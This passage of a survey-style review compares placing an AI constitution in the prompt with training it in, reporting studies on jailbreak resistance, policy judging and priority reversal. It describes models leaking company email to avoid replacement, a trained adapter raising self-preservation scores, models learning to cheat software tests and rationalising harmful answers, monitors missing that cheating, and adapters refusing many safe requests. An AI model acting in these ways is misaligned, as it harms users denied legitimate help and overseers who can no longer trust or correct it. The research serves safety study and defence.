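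None of the experiments with sample conversations tested a long dialogue, a user who keeps pressing the model to break a rule, or a conflict between the developer's rules and the user's. MT-Bench includes only one follow-up, and prompting was already well behind fine-tuning at that point. Xiang's measurements suggest that a prompt's trace fades in base models as more text follows it. A direct test would run a base model prompted with two-turn examples and its fine-tuned version through the same fifty-turn conversations, with rules that the examples don't illustrate.

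## Does a constitution work as well in the prompt as in training?

Companies that start from a trained assistant don't need to teach it what an answer looks like, but they may want it to act on particular principles. They can write those principles into the prompt, train the model on them, or do both.

### The case for the prompt

A constitution in the prompt is easy to read and change, so a hospital and a games company can give the same model different principles. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflect* that fine-tuning is poorly suited to such variety and works best for general principles that a large company settles before release.

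Their method, also called Reflect, needs no training. The model receives the constitution with the user's request and writes an answer $y$. The same model then scores that answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If the lowest score is below a threshold $\tau$, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it:

$$\text{final answer}=\begin{cases}y & \text{if }\min_i s_i\ge\tau\\ \text{revised } y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

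Here $s_i$ is the score for principle $i$, and the experiments used $\tau=3$. In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect his family. Under one of the four principles, the model should ask a question when the answer depends on missing context. The model first answers that the law varies by country, then describes gun dealers in the United States without asking where the user lives. A score below 3 on that principle would trigger a revision.

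Bell and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral. Answers followed the principles more closely when they were checked and revised than when the principles were stated beforehand. Checking and revising especially reduced rare but serious violations. Scores on tests of maths and general knowledge hardly changed. Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising a violation in a finished answer than at avoiding one while writing.

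Another possible explanation is that the constitution works as a reminder, because Reflect puts it into the prompt again at each step. Comparing Reflect with a plain reminder would show how much the scoring and criticism add.

### Judging a conversation by a written policy

Reflect can only correct violations that the model notices. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related skill. Models were given 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three versions of a safety policy, and asked which rules the conversation had broken. An answer counted as exact only if it listed every broken rule and no others.

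| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, exact | Claude Opus 4.7, exact | Gemini 3.5 Flash, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| Similar rules in invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

These scores look worse than they are, because one mistake about one rule makes the whole answer wrong. If GPT-5.5's mistakes were independent, it judged about 96 per cent of individual rules correctly in the first row:

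$$0.54^{1/16}\approx0.96$$

The same calculation gives 96 per cent for the second row and 94 for the third. For GPT-5.5, the longer policy could therefore explain the whole drop between the first two rows, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the exceptions and conditions. The invented terms, however, seem to have caused more mistakes per rule. Real company policies are rarely that unfamiliar, but they often define their own terms.

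The policy and conversation together averaged only 1,600 to 4,300 tokens, so distance can't explain the mistakes. A common mistake was applying an exception because a phrase resembled it, without checking the rest of the conversation. But the models were judging a chatbot's conduct, not their own, and a model may follow a rule better than it can spot violations of it.

### Reversing a priority

A constitution also sets which principle takes priority when two conflict. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, reversed such priorities while keeping the user's request the same. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night. One system prompt told the model to protect people from harm even if that made the answer less complete, and the other told it to give the fully useful answer even at some risk. In the longer constitutions, with up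 to 26 clauses, they reversed only the clause that settled the conflict.

The models didn't obey a clause equally well when it was reversed. Che and Wu tried to predict violations in three Qwen2.5 models from the clause's direction alone. For three pairs of values, this predictor scored an average of 0.69 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model that broke the clause 30 per cent of the time in one direction and 70 per cent in the other would give a score of 0.7. If the models had obeyed equally well in both directions, the score would have been close to 0.5.

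The models' own tendencies probably explain part of this. When the prompt stated no priority, Qwen2.5-7B favoured the value ranked lower by the constitution in eight of ten pairs. For instance, it strongly preferred a user's autonomy to privacy, so a clause that puts privacy first must shift the model's preference further than one that puts autonomy first.

Che and Wu also used five orders of the clauses, but they don't report results for each order separately. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether moving a clause within a constitution changes behaviour.

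A predictor that used the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt could often identify which value would win before the model had written anything. It scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a predictor that used only the text. Changing the hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B also shifted its choices between values. This suggests that a small change inside a model can affect how it weighs its principles.

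### One constitution, two places

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared prompting with training, using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The full text is about 34,000 tokens, so they shortened it to about 7,700 for the system prompt. They also tested a short safety prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests and help fully with legitimate ones.

For the trained version, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on the constitution. Most were stories about AI characters who act on its principles, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advises someone with a dilemma. None contained an attack or a harmful request. Lowet and Kurzeja trained an adapter of about 213,000 numbers on these documents and left the model's roughly 4 billion weights unchanged.

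They trained a second adapter on documents about doing everyday work carefully, such as gardening and home repair, with no ethical content. Then they subtracted it from the first:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,(\Delta W_{\text{constitution}}-\Delta W_{\text{control}})$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, each $\Delta W$ is the change an adapter makes to it, and $\alpha$, which was 1 in the main tests, sets the strength. The subtraction is meant to remove the general effects of training on artificial documents, such as a change of style, and keep the effects of the principles.

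The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | No constitution | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Constitution adapter | Adapter minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message attacks that succeeded | 35% | 13% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 97% | 93% | 95% | 83% | 67% |
| Agent runs that leaked information | 39% | 41% | 21% | 2% | 3% |
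| Safe requests refused | 5% | 10% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| Coding tasks solved | 46% | 44% | 45% | 21% | 25% |
| Correct tool calls | 78% | 77% | 72% | 61% | 64% |

Both prompts worked well against single-message attacks. The adapters in the table did somewhat better, but another trained version, which changes hidden states instead of weights, was about as effective as the prompts.

### What happened at a distance

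In those tests the attack came right after the system prompt. Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 history of the horse between the two. The prompts helped less as the inserted text grew longer, and eventually the model resisted fewer attacks with a prompt than without one. The trained versions kept working at every length.

The length of the inserted text affected resistance even without a constitution. The unprompted model resisted 45 per cent of these attacks with no inserted text, 53 per cent with 8,192 tokens and 36 per cent with 65,536. Comparing the prompted and unprompted models at the same length separates the general effect of length from the loss of the prompt's benefit.

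Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the model's attention to a prompt weakens with distance, while an adapter acts on every token. Weaker attention could explain why the prompt stopped helping, but not why it made things worse than no prompt. Both prompts also discouraged needless refusals, and that instruction may have kept its influence longer, though the experiment didn't test this.

The size of the effect may also depend on the model's design. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-4B use *linear attention*, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so the influence of a distant prompt may weaken differently than in a model that uses only ordinary attention. The test also used only one kind of attack, because the inserted text strongly affected the other kinds even when the model had no constitution.

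### Long conversations and misaligned behaviour

The prompts did almost nothing against attackers who pursued a harmful goal over many turns. The adapter with the control subtracted did much better, but two thirds of these attacks still succeeded. Its benefit also varied between training runs. Against one of the two kinds of attack, it lowered the success rate by 16 points in one run and 34 in another.

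Part of the trained version's advantage comes from subtracting the control, which has no equivalent in a prompt. In another test, an automated attacker that repeatedly refined a single message succeeded 44 per cent of the time against the undefended model. The constitution prompt and the plain constitution adapter each cut this rate by about 25 percentage points, while the adapter with the control subtracted cut it by 41.

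In the leaking test, the model controlled a company's email and could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced. The constitution prompt roughly halved the rate of leaking, while both adapters nearly eliminated it. The prompt can therefore influence an agent when the prompt is close to the relevant text.

Lowet and Kurzeja also had Claude models act out long scenarios with the model and score six kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, from 1 to 10. Neither prompt had a significant effect on the average score. The adapter with the control subtracted lowered it by 2.4 points. But a much simpler method, which pushes the model's hidden states towards refusal and uses no constitution, lowered it by about the same amount, so it isn't clear that the constitution's content made the difference on this test. The content mattered more in the multi-turn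 attacks, where the simpler method helped much less.

The plain constitution adapter made one score worse, raising the self-preservation rating by more than a point in all three runs, from a low starting level of 2. Subtracting the control adapter removed nearly all of that increase.

### What training cost, and what the comparison leaves open

The adapters made the model refuse many more safe requests. Lowet and Kurzeja describe the loss in coding and tool use as moderate, but the adapter with the control subtracted cut the share of coding tasks solved from 46 to 25 per cent. The version that changes hidden states reduced it by only about 8 points. A company can lower $\alpha$ to get fewer refusals, but this weakens the protection.

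The prompt held a summary of the constitution, while the adapter learned from 45 million tokens of examples that a much stronger model wrote from the full text. Because the material differed, the experiment doesn't show that weights preserve a given text better than a prompt does, though a company choosing between the two methods would face a similar difference. The prompt also always came before the inserted text, so a reminder after that text might have restored some of the benefit.

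The effects were generally smaller and less consistent in the other three models tested than in Qwen3.5-4B. The largest of the four models had 8 billion weights, and larger models may follow a distant prompt better. Lowet and Kurzeja also expect adapters to add less to models whose normal training already includes a constitution.

### Later training can override a trained constitution

Lowet and Kurzeja adapted their documents from a method in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can help it behave well in new situations, and that the effect of training on documents about a constitution lasted through later harmlessness training. But a model trained directly on cases like those in a test improved on that test but not on separate audits, so a trained principle may apply more narrowly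 than its wording suggests.

The effects of training on a constitution can also weaken when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules. Three were about avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. Afterwards the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which it had rarely done before.

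They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as another kind of task. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests before this training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. The versions trained on a constitution started at no more than 1.4 per cent and reached 60 per cent after 60 steps. After 120 steps, they were about as harmful as the original model.

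Continuing to reward the model for following its constitution on some of the other requests slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. A model whose constitution had no rule about harm resisted the change about as well, so the rule doesn't seem to have provided the protection.

Khursheed and colleagues also tried putting the constitution back into the prompt and starting the model's reasoning with a reminder, but neither brought harmful answers close to their earlier level. In 92 per cent of harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because the request concerned "just a small weapon", so the models hadn't simply forgotten their rules. After the same training, the original model's reasoning included such an argument in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

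A second experiment rewarded models for passing software tests by cheating. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the models with a trained constitution learned to cheat too. Mixing in conversational questions about the constitution didn't help, and what they taught didn't carry over to coding. But on short written tasks unlike the training, the models with a trained constitution cheated about half as often as the original.

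The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from American interests. This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, but Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, and justifying a rule against harm by America's reputation is a strange way to test whether good reasons help.

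The training was deliberately extreme. The disguise appeared in half the requests in each batch, and every coding environment allowed cheating. A company is unlikely to reward harmful answers on purpose, but it could reward cheating by accident if its tests have gaps.

### A prompt against a trained habit

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested whether a constitution in the prompt can correct bad behavior learned in training. They trained Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, or to prefer one side of a choice, such as an immediate reward over a larger one later. Then they gave it a system prompt containing a constitution that required the opposite.

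The models followed the constitution less and less over ten rounds of training. In their reasoning, they increasingly twisted its principles to support what training had rewarded. In one case, the constitution favoured long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward and argued that the user might not need the later reward in a year.

Most versions of the prompt first asked the model what it thought the right answer was and then went through the principles. Compliance was higher on average when the prompt simply told the model to follow the constitution, but in most settings it still fell as training went on.

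The constitution was in the system prompt and no long conversation followed it, so better placement would probably not have solved the problem. However, Howe and Carroll tested one small model, trained it only on the behaviour that the constitution opposed, and ran each experiment once. A developer's prompt may work better against a behaviour that is less strongly trained.

### Using both

Developers often use a constitution in the prompt to produce training data. In a form of context distillation, Khursheed and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with its constitution in the prompt, filtered out answers that broke the rules, and trained the model on the rest with the constitution removed from the prompt. Reflect can supply similar data, because each revision produces a weaker and a stronger answer to the same request. A company could therefore test a principle in the prompt, correct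 its wording, and train it into the model once it works.

Principles that should hold in every conversation are the best candidates for training, while local rules, such as the bicycle shop's price rule, still have to go in the prompt.

An adapter falls between putting a constitution in the prompt and training it into the model's weights. The company that runs the model can keep the adapter separate from those weights and change the adapter's strength for each conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising the strength when a monitor detects repeated attacks, so that the model can stay helpful on safe requests instead of ending the conversation.

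A second model can also check each answer against the written policy. Zhang and colleagues found in *SafePyramid* that when an open model built for such checks judged one rule at a time, its average score on a more lenient measure rose from 23.6 to 52.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 gained only about one point. The drawback is that a policy with thirty rules then needs thirty checks for each answer.

Developers also have to decide whether the checking model should see the reasoning behind an answer. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, a small checker often caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A stronger checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake at most twice in about 60 cases. But Khursheed and colleagues found that on one set of coding tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more of the cheating by models with a trained constitution when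 it couldn't see their reasoning.
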